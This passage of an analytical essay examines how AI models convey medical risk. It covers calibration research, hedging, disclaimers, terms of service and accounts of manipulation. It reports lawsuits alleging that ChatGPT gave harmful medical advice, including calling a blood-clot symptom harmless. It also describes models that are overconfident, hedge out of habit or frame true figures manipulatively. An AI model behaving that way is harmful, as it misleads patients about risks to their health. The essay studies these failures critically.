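The Brier score is poor at detecting mistakes about rare harms. If nerve damage follows 1 in 200 operations, an assistant that always says 0.5% will score about 0.004975, and one that says it never happens will score 0.005. The scores are nearly identical, although it would be dangerous to tell a violinist that nerve damage never happens. A logarithmic score would expose the mistake, because its penalty is infinite when something happens that the forecaster called impossible. But in a test of 200 operations, there is a 37% chance that nobody has nerve damage, in which case "never"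 gets a perfect score on either measure. For rare risks, an assistant's accuracy depends mostly on whether it reports good studies faithfully.

### The rate, the uncertainty and the assistant's own mistakes

"There may be some risk of nerve damage" could mean that the damage is rare, that researchers don't know how rare it is, or that the assistant isn't sure of its facts. Users need to know which, because they would respond differently to each.

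Suppose the rate of 1 in 200 in the operation case comes from a study in which 5 of 1,000 patients had nerve damage. Another 1,000 patients might easily have included 3 cases or 9. A 95% confidence interval, the usual way to express this uncertainty, runs from about 2 to 12 in 1,000. If the study had found 50 cases among 10,000 patients, the rate would be the same but the interval would narrow to about 4 to 7 in 1,000.

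The wider range could matter to the violinist. The earlier threshold of 60, below which surgery is the better choice, would rise to 150 if the true rate were 2 in 1,000 and fall to 25 if it were 12 in 1,000. If she puts the damage at 100, surgery is better at the low rate and physiotherapy is better at the high rate. If she has to decide today and goes by expected value, only her best estimate of the rate counts. She can use the range to judge how much she might gain by waiting to find out more, perhaps by asking the surgeon for their own results.

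An assistant can make mistakes, such as remembering a figure for a different operation, that opening the paper would correct but a larger study would not. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec gave incorrect medication dosages as an example of an execution error, and listed expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the impact of such errors.

An assistant can state the observed rate, the uncertainty around it, and its own confidence in the figures separately: "In a study of 1,000 patients, 5 had permanent nerve damage. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 12 in 1,000. I'm quoting the study from memory, so it's worth checking the figures with your surgeon." "I'm 90% sure that the risk is 1 in 200" is shorter, but a hurried reader could easily think the 90% describes the operation.

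### Whether the average fits the user

A published rate is an average over the people in a study. A user belongs to many groups, such as women, people in their forties, people with diabetes and patients of a particular hospital, and each group may have a different rate. Deciding which group's rate to use is known as the reference-class problem.

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 patients in the study had diabetes, and 3 of the 5 injuries were among them. The rate is 15 in 1,000 for people with diabetes and 2.5 in 1,000 for everyone else. An assistant that told everybody "5 in 1,000" would be perfectly calibrated across the whole group, but its figure would be a third of the actual rate for people with diabetes and twice the actual rate for the others. The thresholds would be 20 for people with diabetes and 120 for everyone else, so a violinist who puts the damage at 100 would do better with physiotherapy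 if she has diabetes and with surgery if she doesn't.

Using a narrower group can help, but narrower groups have less data. Three cases among 200 patients are compatible with a rate from about 3 to 43 in 1,000. That range includes 5 in 1,000, so diabetes may make no difference. In *The Theory of Probability*, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach (1949) recommended the narrowest group for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible, but someone still has to decide how reliable the statistics must be.

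Sometimes the figure for a narrower group is well established and very different from the average. The 9–10% chance of shoulder dystocia in *Montgomery* applied to mothers with diabetes, and the average for all mothers would have greatly understated their risk. Studies can also differ in what they count as harm. In *Chester*, the expert's figure was higher than the surgeon's, but it also covered other serious risks.

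An assistant usually knows less about the user than a doctor would, but it can ask about the one or two facts that would change the risk estimate most. If no good estimate exists for people like the user, it can give the average, name the group it comes from and say whether the user's risk is probably higher or lower. It should not multiply the average by a guess and present the result as the user's personal risk.

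### How well models state their confidence

Most research on calibration in language models concerns the chance that the model is mistaken. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and asked them to state the probability that each answer was right. Some questions involved spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic or recalling particular words from famous books. Others were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

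Each question had four options, so someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, mainly because it was very confident about wrong answers to the spatial and word-recall questions.

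A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, about the same as the best models, but answered only 70.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Someone who is right 70.5% of the time and always states 70.5% confidence would score 0.208, while the equivalent score at 82.7% is 0.143. The volunteer improved on this baseline by much more than Gemini did, so was probably better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, this was only one person, and newer models have since come out.

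*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) explains why a model's stated confidence might be unreliable. It is more generated text, and the model has learned how people express confidence rather than how often they are right when they do. The best results on *ConfidenceBench* suggest that this is too pessimistic about the strongest models, although a model could do fairly well just by learning which kinds of question people find hard. The explanation fits small models better. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence ratings more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers are right.

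Models also have trouble describing uncertainty about a rate. In the experiment described earlier, Cerda-Mardini and colleagues asked the models to describe how certain a prediction was. Each prediction consisted of 100 simulated estimates of a probability, sometimes tightly clustered and sometimes more spread out. GPT-5.4, which was almost perfect at describing likelihood, scored only 0.37 out of 1 for certainty, and no model scored above 0.40. Most of the time, the models chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", regardless of how spread out the estimates were. Giving them the exact likelihood and sample size didn't help.

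The scoring was rather harsh because it penalised models that never used the extreme phrases. Even the most spread-out estimates were about as precise as a study of 50 people, so "completely uncertain" would have been a strange choice. GPT-5.4 scored 0.57 on a different measure, based on variance. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues suggest that some of the caution may be appropriate. But a model that describes studies of 50 and 950 people in the same words still leaves out information a patient could use.

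Training may cause part of the problem. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite evidence that training on human ratings of answers, a standard step in making an assistant, distorts a model's internal probabilities. Other training can help. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes an early project that taught GPT-3 to state its confidence as a percentage. Another project trained models with a simulated listener who accepts or rejects their answers, which rewards a model for sounding sure only when it is right. More time to reason may also help. In *ConfidenceBench*, where lower scores are better, GPT-5 scored 0.141 at its low reasoning setting, 0.117 at its standard setting and 0.121 at its high setting.

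These methods don't always work. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tried to teach Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to state a confidence that reflected how consistently it gave the same answer. The preregistered experiment failed, and the method worked only after a later modification.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) builds a dictionary that gives hedging phrases a range of confidence scores, so that software can choose a phrase to match a probability. Each phrase gets up to 180 scores, but these seem to come from language models, not people, so a patient may understand "probably" differently from the models.

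### What readers infer

A model can have useful information about its own reliability that never reaches the reader. It assigns a probability to each possible next word as it writes, and researchers can use these probabilities to measure how strongly it favours an answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this internal confidence with readers' estimates of the chance that each answer was correct. The 301 American participants read GPT-3.5's and PaLM2's answers to exam questions, or GPT-4o's answers to trivia questions.

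The study measured discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer had received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so chance would give 0.5. The models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78, while readers of the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. On the exam questions, readers also overestimated how often the models were right. In UC Irvine's announcement of the study (2025), Steyvers called this "a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know".

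Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at spotting errors. The detail in an assistant's careful answer about an operation may therefore persuade the user even when the main figure is wrong.

In a further experiment, the explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the cases where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, readers' estimates were closer to the truth, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This analysis was a simulation using existing ratings, and the thresholds for "sure" and "not sure" came from the same data, so the improvement might be smaller with a working assistant.

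Matching the phrases to confidence did not help participants answer the exam questions correctly. Most of them knew little about the subjects, so when they doubted an answer, they had no better one to give. Unlike these participants, a patient who doubts a complication rate can ask the surgeon about it.

*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a more encouraging result with medical questions. In an experiment with 404 people, first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" made participants less likely to agree with an AI system and more accurate overall, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. First-person phrasing makes it clearer that the doubt is about the system rather than the state of medical knowledge.

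### Why hedging every answer is inaccurate

A hedge helps users decide which answers to check only if it appears on a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. Suppose that 100 of an assistant's 1,000 answers are wrong. If all 1,000 include "I may be mistaken", an answer with that phrase has a 10% chance of being wrong, the same as an answer picked at random. If the phrase instead appears on 60 of the wrong answers and 90 of the right ones, an answer with it has a 40% chance of being wrong, and an answer without it has about a 5% chance.

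Hedging out of habit is a form of miscalibration. An assistant that writes "I'm not sure" before answers that are right 95% of the time understates its accuracy, while small models that always report near-certainty overstate theirs. In both cases, the stated confidence doesn't change with the evidence.

Missing a needed warning can do much more harm than giving a needless one, which is a good reason to warn people even at low probabilities. A violinist could lose the use of her hand for lack of a warning that takes a few seconds to read. If a missed warning is 50 times as bad as a needless one, the assistant should warn whenever the chance that the warning is needed exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. Many answers would still fall below that level and need no warning.

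The argument also does not justify inflating the figure. If the assistant says 1 in 50 instead of 1 in 200 to be safe, it counts the seriousness of the injury twice, because the user's judgment of how bad the injury would be already includes it. The threshold falls from 60 to 15, and anyone whose own value falls between the two will turn down an operation that would have suited them.

An assistant that gives only the answers it is sure of may withhold many correct ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a model that is well calibrated but only moderately good at identifying its errors. To reduce its error rate from 25% to 5%, the model would have to discard more than half of its correct answers. Users would probably be better off getting those answers with an honest statement of doubt.

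The developer has a stronger case if the assistant can't tell its good answers from its bad ones, because expressing the same doubt about all of them would then be accurate. But the assistant could do this once, with a number, such as "I get about 1 in 10 questions like this wrong". A user who didn't know the error rate would learn something from reading that once, but not from reading it again under every answer. A standing notice that AI can make mistakes is less informative because it doesn't give the rate.

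Some developers are already cutting back on hedging. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for March 2026 report that GPT-5.3 Instant produces fewer unnecessary caveats, and that benchmarks don't always reveal problems with tone, relevance and conversational flow. A calibration test could show whether the removed caveats were uninformative.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Experts sometimes leave out a range because they fear that people will trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people on topics such as immigration and global warming, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Some participants read a figure alone, some read it with a numerical range, and others with a verbal statement that it was uncertain.

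People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. This is probably because a range shows how wrong the figure could be, while "there is some uncertainty" leaves readers to guess. So an assistant that says "between 2 and 12 in 1,000" should lose less trust than one that says the true rate could be higher or lower.

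Telling people that the evidence is poor seems to have a larger effect. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health information about COVID-19*, found that people trusted information less when told the evidence behind it was low quality than when told it was high quality. This does not seem to be a reason to withhold that information, since weak evidence deserves less trust.

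Neither study involved patients deciding whether to have an operation. A frightened patient may find a range more unsettling than a newspaper reader does, and may focus only on the 12. Giving the best estimate before the range is a reasonable precaution.

### OpenAI's section on capabilities and limits

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its Model Spec. The release notes include only the section's title, and the same entry lists a clarification of how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. OpenAI had already asked the assistant to be forthright about its confidence and capabilities in the October 2025 version, but the separate section made this idea more prominent.

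OpenAI reorganised the whole document ten weeks later. According to Newsroom America, the October 2026 version lists honesty and transparency as a value, which includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The aim of the August section therefore survived, though its title may have changed.

An assistant could appear to follow a rule about being clear about its limits by adding "I could be wrong" to every answer. To check whether it is following the rule, OpenAI would have to compare the confidence in the assistant's answers with how often they are right, separately for subjects such as surgery and medicines. A good average across all subjects could hide overconfidence in the ones where mistakes are most harmful.

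## What disclaimers and warnings achieve

Suppose an assistant adds three sentences to its answer about the operation described earlier. "This is not medical advice" is a disclaimer, a general statement used mainly to limit the company's liability. "Don't eat for six hours before the anaesthetic" is a warning, meant to stop the patient from doing something dangerous. "Of every 1,000 patients, 5 have permanent nerve damage" is a disclosure, which gives the patient information for making a choice.

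A disclaimer has served its purpose if the company wins in court, even if no user read it. The warning to fast before surgery has worked if patients arrive with empty stomachs. The risk figure is harder to judge by results, because a patient who reads it and has the operation may have used it just as well as one who reads it and chooses physiotherapy.

ChatGPT and Gemini show a short notice with their conversations, along the lines of "AI can make mistakes". It is partly a disclaimer and partly a warning to check the answer.

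### Testing the notice against detailed cards

In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared this notice with much fuller information in an experiment with 500 American adults. They registered their hypotheses in advance and randomly assigned participants to five groups. A baseline group of 116 saw only the notice, at the bottom of a simulated chatbot.

The other 384 first worked through a set of cards. Each card briefly described a risk of using language models and showed an example conversation about health, with the reason the reply was inappropriate. Two groups read about general risks, and two read about risks specific to health. Within each pair, one group also read cards on how models work, such as that they generate text from probabilities and that their sources are hard to trace. Participants rated how important each card was, said whether they already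 knew the information, and wrote a short reflection after each set.

Everyone then read the same five conversations, about diabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating, in which ChatGPT wrote the replies. Afterwards they rated eleven statements about trusting AI with their health, including one about confidently acting on its advice. They also answered one question about how confident they were in deciding when and whether to use language models for health information.

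Average trust was 2.73 on a five-point scale among people who had read cards and 3.13 in the baseline group, a moderate difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Health-specific cards lowered trust by 0.26 standard deviations more than general ones. The cards on how models work seemed to lower it a little more, but that difference could be due to chance (p = .071).

Zhou and colleagues had predicted that the cards would also make people more confident about when to rely on a model. Confidence was slightly lower with the cards (3.85 compared with 3.97), but the difference could easily be chance (p = .227). The written reflections suggest why confidence didn't rise. Many people resolved to be careful and to verify important information but rarely said what they would verify or how.

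The effect also depended on the task. Participants rated how comfortable they would be using a language model and using an ordinary web search for five kinds of help. The table shows, in standard deviations, how far the cards shifted their preference from the model toward web search.

| Kind of help | Shift away from the model | p |
|---|---|---|
| Answering medical questions | 0.29 | .006 |
| Managing an impairment or condition | 0.30 | .008 |
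| Therapeutic mental health support | 0.25 | .055 |
| Healthy lifestyle guidance | 0.11 | .441 |
| Emotional companionship | 0.07 | .596 |

The first two results remain significant after a strict correction for running five tests. Companionship was the only task for which every group preferred the model. Zhou and colleagues suggest that lonely people value an immediate reply without judgment, and notice those benefits more easily than the risks. A search engine is also a poor substitute for company, so preferring the model to one may not mean much here.

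### Who the cards helped

Before the experiment, participants answered two questions testing their knowledge of language models. In the baseline group, people who did worst on these questions trusted models most and felt surest about when to use them. They may have had little chance to learn otherwise. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,773 news articles, press releases, videos and Reddit posts about language models in health and found that few explained how the models generate text.

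The cards reduced trust most among the people who knew least, bringing their trust closer to that of better-informed participants. Confidence rose only among people who already knew more. These findings are exploratory and rely on a weak, two-question measure of knowledge. The researchers also ran at least ten analyses of this kind, and only the result for confidence (p = .001) would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

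Higher confidence may not have been the right goal. Someone who knows little about language models but feels sure when to trust them should feel less sure after reading about their failures. The average could therefore have stayed flat because some people usefully lost confidence while others usefully gained it.

### Less trust or better judgment

The experiment can't show whether the notice has any effect, because the baseline group saw it and there was no group that saw neither the notice nor the cards. The comparison also favours the cards, since the groups that read them spent several extra minutes rating and writing about AI's failings. Some of the fall in trust may come from that exercise, which few companies could get their users to complete. Participants who had just read a series of bad AI answers may also have guessed what the researchers expected.

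The largest gap is that nobody measured whether people relied on models more correctly afterwards. A general fall in trust makes people ignore good answers as well as bad ones. Suppose 90 of an assistant's 100 answers are right, and a user who can't tell which are wrong follows 80% of them. The user follows 72 right answers and 8 wrong ones. If a warning reduces the share to 60%, the user follows 54 right answers and 6 wrong ones. The warning prevents 2 mistakes but makes the user ignore 18 more right answers, so it is worthwhile only if following a wrong answer is more than 9 times as bad as ignoring a right one. That may well be true of drug doses, but probably not of recipes.

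*To Rely or Not to Rely?*, a 2025 experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson, measured how 400 people acted on advice from a language model. Participants worked on logic problems from a law school admission test and estimated quantities in images, then saw the model's advice. One of the interventions was a disclaimer about relying on that advice. The interventions made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but generally did not improve their ability to follow the model when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. This is roughly the result to expect from a warning that is the same on every answer. Hedges that vary with the model's confidence have a better chance of helping.

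### Disclaimers in medical answers

AI models put disclaimers in their medical answers much less often than they used to. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, gave successive generations of models 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images (500 each of mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin). They searched the output for phrases reminding users that an AI's answer is no substitute for professional advice. By 2025, most models produced no such phrases. The share of answers that included one fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025 among language models, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 among models that interpret images.

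Sharma and colleagues regard this as the loss of a safeguard and want developers to restore disclaimers, adapted to the clinical context of each answer. Adapting them is the more persuasive part of the proposal, because counting stock phrases doesn't show whether the answers disclosed the risks that mattered. An answer that ends with "I am not a doctor" could omit the chance of nerve damage and the symptoms that need a doctor, and an answer with no disclaimer could include both.

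The fall is still worrying for medical images. Few users can check a reading of their own mammogram, and a confident misreading could lead someone to skip an appointment. A sentence referring them to a radiologist would be an ordinary and useful warning.

The counts end in 2025, and newer models may behave differently. OpenAI advertised fewer unnecessary caveats in March 2026, so a return to the 2022 rate seems unlikely, at least for ChatGPT.

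### Why people stop noticing

People respond less to a warning each time they see it, an effect known as habituation. Zhou and colleagues showed their cards only once, so the best evidence comes from computer security. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes while they viewed security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention declined over the week, though it partly recovered between days. In a second experiment, people installed phone apps over three weeks and saw warnings about what each app could access. They heeded the warnings less and less, but the decline was much slower when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

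Prescribing software alerts doctors to allergies and drug interactions. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so overriding them was often sensible. But doctors who are used to dismissing irrelevant alerts may also dismiss an important one without reading it.

However, people don't always ignore warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) studied more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked past about a quarter of Chrome's warnings about malicious and fraudulent sites, but about 70% of its warnings about faulty security certificates. The two kinds of warning differed in both design and how often they were false alarms, so the comparison doesn't show why users responded differently.

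The notice in a chatbot is easy to ignore because it looks the same every time, doesn't interrupt anything, and usually accompanies answers that are fine. Changing its colour or wording might attract attention, but users would still learn nothing about the answer in front of them. It would be better to save prominent warnings for answers that could lead to serious harm and where the user can do something about it. Research on frightening messages suggests that they tend to work better when they include a way to respond.

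### The case against mandated disclosure

The American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and their book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that laws requiring disclosure seldom help the people they are meant to help. Such a law works only if legislators pick the right information, companies or doctors present it well, and the public reads, understands and uses it.

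Ben-Shahar and Schneider also describe two ways in which people get too much information. One document may be too long to absorb. Even short documents can fail because people receive so many of them, including mortgage terms, privacy policies, drug leaflets and consent forms. Legislators who consider each disclosure separately have little reason to notice the total. Ben-Shahar and Schneider add that most people facing an unfamiliar decision want advice more than data, and that disclosure rules can displace regulation that would protect people better.

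In *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures* (2013), Richard Craswell points out that a disclosure can also work by giving sellers a reason to improve their products. Counting the readers who understood it would then miss much of its effect. A company that had to publish how often its assistant gets medical questions wrong would have a reason to reduce the rate, even if few users looked it up. "AI can make mistakes" creates no such pressure, because every company can display it regardless of how good its model is.

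There is also evidence that well-made information helps patients. A 2024 Cochrane review of 209 studies found that patients who used decision aids knew more and had more accurate ideas of the risks. Decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites that set out the options and their likely outcomes. Ben-Shahar and Schneider could accept this finding, since researchers design and test decision aids carefully, while lawyers write the typical mandated form. People's right to know what they are agreeing to is also a reason to tell a patient about the risk of nerve damage, but it hardly justifies a notice that contains no information about the decision.

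An assistant can avoid some of the problems Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe by answering when the user is making the decision, leaving out what doesn't apply, and giving advice along with the figures. This works only if its developer doesn't add another standard disclaimer each time someone complains.

### Disclosure as absolution

A company can also use disclosure to excuse a product it should have fixed. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, argue that consent can justify an otherwise wrongful act only where the choice depends on the patient's own preferences. A patient may reasonably choose whether to use a chatbot that screens for depression before a therapy appointment. By contrast, neither the patient nor the doctor can typically opt out of a hospital system that alerts staff to patients at risk of sepsis. Whether that system is accurate enough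 is a question of safety and fairness that the hospital must settle before using it.

They apply the same reasoning to a doctor who has credible reason to think an AI tool is faulty. A reasonable patient would want to know this, so the materiality test seems to call for disclosure. But asking for the patient's consent doesn't make it acceptable to use a tool the doctor doesn't trust. Even the chatbot needs evidence that it is safe and effective before anyone offers patients the choice.

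The risk of nerve damage is irreducible, so the right response is to tell the patient and let them choose. But if a developer could halve its assistant's error rate in medicine at reasonable cost, half of those errors are avoidable. A notice that errors happen is no substitute for preventing them, and it is honest only about the errors that remain.

Users can't agree to an error rate that nobody has told them, even when they choose to use an assistant. A developer might reply, with some justification, that this choice still matters, because hospital patients have little say over the software around them. Many people also ask an assistant because they can't get or afford an appointment, and a very demanding standard might leave them with nothing. Spector-Bagdady and London discuss medical institutions, and they don't answer the harder question of how much evidence a general-purpose assistant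 needs before it discusses health.

### What users agree to

The clearest disclaimers are in the terms of service. Loyal Agents, a project that proposes duties of loyalty for AI agents, compared the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. All four shifted risk to the user, including the risk of relying on the output or treating it as professional advice, and none expressly included a duty of loyalty. Paid subscriptions did not materially change these terms.

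The companies limit their responsibility in similar ways. Anthropic provides Claude "as is", without promising that it will work properly, and makes users responsible for confirming its answers and for what they do with them. Google limits its liability to $200 or twelve months of fees, whichever is greater. xAI, which makes Grok, limits its liability to $100 or the fees paid. Loyal Agents notes that a business building its own product on one of these models can still promise its customers more.

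If a company's terms capped its liability at $200, that would be poor compensation for a violinist who lost the use of her hand because of an AI assistant's wrong answer, but the cap might not be enforceable. In Britain, for example, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 prevents businesses from using consumer terms to exclude or restrict liability for death or personal injury resulting from negligence. Such terms may therefore protect a company less than they appear to, while discouraging injured users from making a claim. Even without the cap, the violinist would have to prove that the company was negligent and that its answer led to her injury.

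The terms are nearly worthless as advice on how to use the answers. A user who reads that they must check everything knows no more about what to check than the participants in Zhou and colleagues' experiment did.

### The lawsuits over ChatGPT's medical advice

Several plaintiffs have asked American courts to hold OpenAI liable for what ChatGPT told them or their relatives. One is Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida, who sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in July 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) gives a detailed account of his side only, and no court has yet tested its allegations.

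According to his lawyers, Winters asked ChatGPT in October 2024 why part of his thigh went numb, and the answer included advice to consult a healthcare provider. By February 2025, ChatGPT was interpreting his test results without that advice and offering to help with a treatment plan. The lawyers allege that the disclaimers became rarer as the conversations grew longer. ChatGPT later told him that his dizzy spells would not be serious until he had had at least 8 to 10 more, and encouraged him to stay in a recliner and limit his movement. When he mentioned tenderness in his groin, it called this "not something dangerous". Hours later, on 13 July 2025, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him. His doctors thought his immobility was a likely cause.

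Tech Justice Law calls the notice under the conversations, "ChatGPT-4o can make mistakes. Check important info.", a "small, meager label". It argues that a prudent company would have clearly restricted medical use, prominently disclosed that the medical advice was inaccurate, and warned users not to substitute it for a professional's. The suit also alleges defective design and the unlicensed practice of medicine. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* reports that Winters wants OpenAI to suspend its ChatGPT Health product until independent auditors judge it safe. OpenAI says its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026).

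Most of the warnings on that list are still general. If the allegations are accurate, Winters needed to hear that weeks of sitting still make blood clots more likely, and that tenderness in the groin can be a sign of one. He could have acted on that the same day. His family had urged him to seek care, and people at his church thought he was crazy not to go to hospital, so a larger label probably would not have changed his mind, but a specific warning from the source he trusted most might have. A disclaimer is especially weak beside an answer that calls a symptom harmless, because the user has to decide which to believe and only the answer addresses their own case.

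The complaint also points out that OpenAI introduced its rule against seeking tailored medical advice without a professional's involvement only in October 2025, months after Winters's illness. Its earlier policies prohibited people from using ChatGPT to give medical advice to others. Refusing every medical question would be a mistake, but if the assistant continues to give tailored advice to anyone who asks, the newer rule makes the user responsible without preventing the harm.

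Winters's case is one of several. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* describes *Turner-Scott v. OpenAI*, a May 2026 suit in which a family alleges wrongful death, failure to warn and unlicensed practice after ChatGPT recommended drug doses. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) reports that David Rosenthal alleged in October that ChatGPT helped him choose medications and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that later that month, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over a schedule ChatGPT allegedly designed for reducing her anti-seizure medicine.

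In February 2026, a San Francisco court began coordinating a group of earlier suits over other harms from ChatGPT, according to Tech Justice Law's page about one of them. No ruling on any of the medical-advice claims had been reported by early December 2026.

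## When telling someone about a risk becomes manipulation

The medical lawsuits mostly concern answers that the plaintiffs say were wrong, but an assistant can also lead someone into a poor decision with only true statements, through its selection and wording. A clinic that sells operations might have its assistant dwell on the 995 patients in 1,000 who escape nerve damage. A cautious developer might prefer that the assistant describe in detail what happened to one of the five who didn't. A user could reasonably feel manipulated in either case.

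### Persuasion, coercion and nudging

Rational persuasion means giving people reasons they can evaluate. An assistant does this if it says that surgery relieves pain in 300 more people per 1,000 than physiotherapy does. Coercion means restricting people's options until only one is reasonable. A surgeon would coerce a patient by refusing her all other pain relief unless she agreed to an operation. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) points out that people usually know when someone is persuading or coercing them.

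A nudge is a deliberate change to how a choice is presented, intended to steer people without forcing them. The economist Richard Thaler and the law professor Cass Sunstein, who introduced the idea, give the example of a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level. Susser and colleagues think this placement may well be manipulative, because it tries to work outside people's conscious awareness and takes advantage of a bias in how they decide. They don't object to nutrition labels, which are also nudges but encourage people to stop and think.

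### Three accounts of manipulation

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally exploits a weakness in someone's decision-making, in a way the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily discover. Lying and slanted wording are two methods. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last substantially revised March 2026), this definition doesn't easily account for nagging and guilt trips, which are hard to miss. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who use such tactics are usually trying to hide them and failing, but that seems a strained description of a teenager nagging for a phone.

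In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) defines manipulation as trying to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from certain ideals. Under these ideals, beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones that bear on the decision. Emotions should fit the facts and draw attention to what matters most. A true statement can move someone away from these ideals if it is irrelevant or distracts from something more important. Noggle admits that reasonable people disagree about which facts are relevant and how much fear a situation deserves.

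In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection. He leaves "sufficiently" vague on purpose because he thinks manipulation comes in degrees. A common sign of manipulation is that people justifiably feel betrayed when they learn what happened.

All three accounts require someone who is trying to influence the person, so they are hard to apply to an assistant that may have no intentions in the ordinary sense. The philosopher Michael Klenk's 2022 definition fits assistants better. He defines a manipulator as someone who influences people without caring whether the method shows them real reasons. A company would meet this definition if it trained its assistant to use whatever wording users rated highest and never checked what they understood.

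In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, Klenk and Hancock argue that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers have to test whether a technique reduces autonomy. A violinist who reads a slanted answer, questions her surgeon and decides by her own priorities has probably lost little autonomy.

### Three true statements about the operation

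Suppose an assistant tells a user that "99.5% are unharmed". This is true of permanent nerve damage, but not of infections or a week of soreness. If the developer chose the wording because it sells operations, it counts as hidden influence, since few readers notice how a positive frame affects them. On Noggle's account, the verdict also depends on the reader. Someone who imagines that 1 patient in 5 loses the use of a hand would end up with a more accurate belief, while someone who was already complacent might stop paying attention to the risk. Sunstein would probably be lenient, because he thinks people who read about losses can still work out the overall effect, and the same should apply to people who read about gains. But readers can't weigh the harm here, because the sentence doesn't say what the injury is.

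"1 in 200 is maimed for life" describes the injury, but with a loaded word. The word is in plain view, so Susser and colleagues would have less reason to object to it than to the 99.5% figure. Noggle would have more reason to object, because he lists loaded language among the manipulator's techniques. "Maimed" might be a fair word to use for a violinist who can no longer feel the strings, but it would mislead someone who faces a numb patch on one finger. Sunstein gives the similar example of officials who say a risk will "triple" when it rises from 1 to 3 in 100,000. He thinks it reasonable to call this mild manipulation, because they chose the ratio to frighten people.

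The third statement is a vivid and accurate story about one patient, who woke from surgery unable to button a shirt. Readers can see that it is a story, but not that the assistant passed over 199 others. On Noggle's account, telling the story is manipulative if it makes a rare outcome seem like the main fact about the operation. The story could also correct a mistake, because people who have never lost feeling in a hand may not realise how much they rely on that feeling. Sunstein asks whether people understand more after seeing graphic health warnings, and an AI company could ask the same about the story.

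In all of these accounts, whether a statement is manipulative depends on more than its wording. Susser and colleagues look at what the speaker conceals, Noggle at the reader's state of mind, and Sunstein at whether the reader had a fair chance to think. An assistant can reveal its reasons and give people enough to think about in any conversation. Knowing whether a stranger's fear is already too high or too low is much harder, so Noggle's account is the least practical guide for a single answer, although it probably best explains what is wrong with the loaded word.

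### Fairness without a neutral frame

An assistant can't avoid these problems by presenting the bare facts, because it still has to choose how to word each number. It can give the number of patients who are harmed, the number who aren't, or both, but if it gives both, one has to come first.

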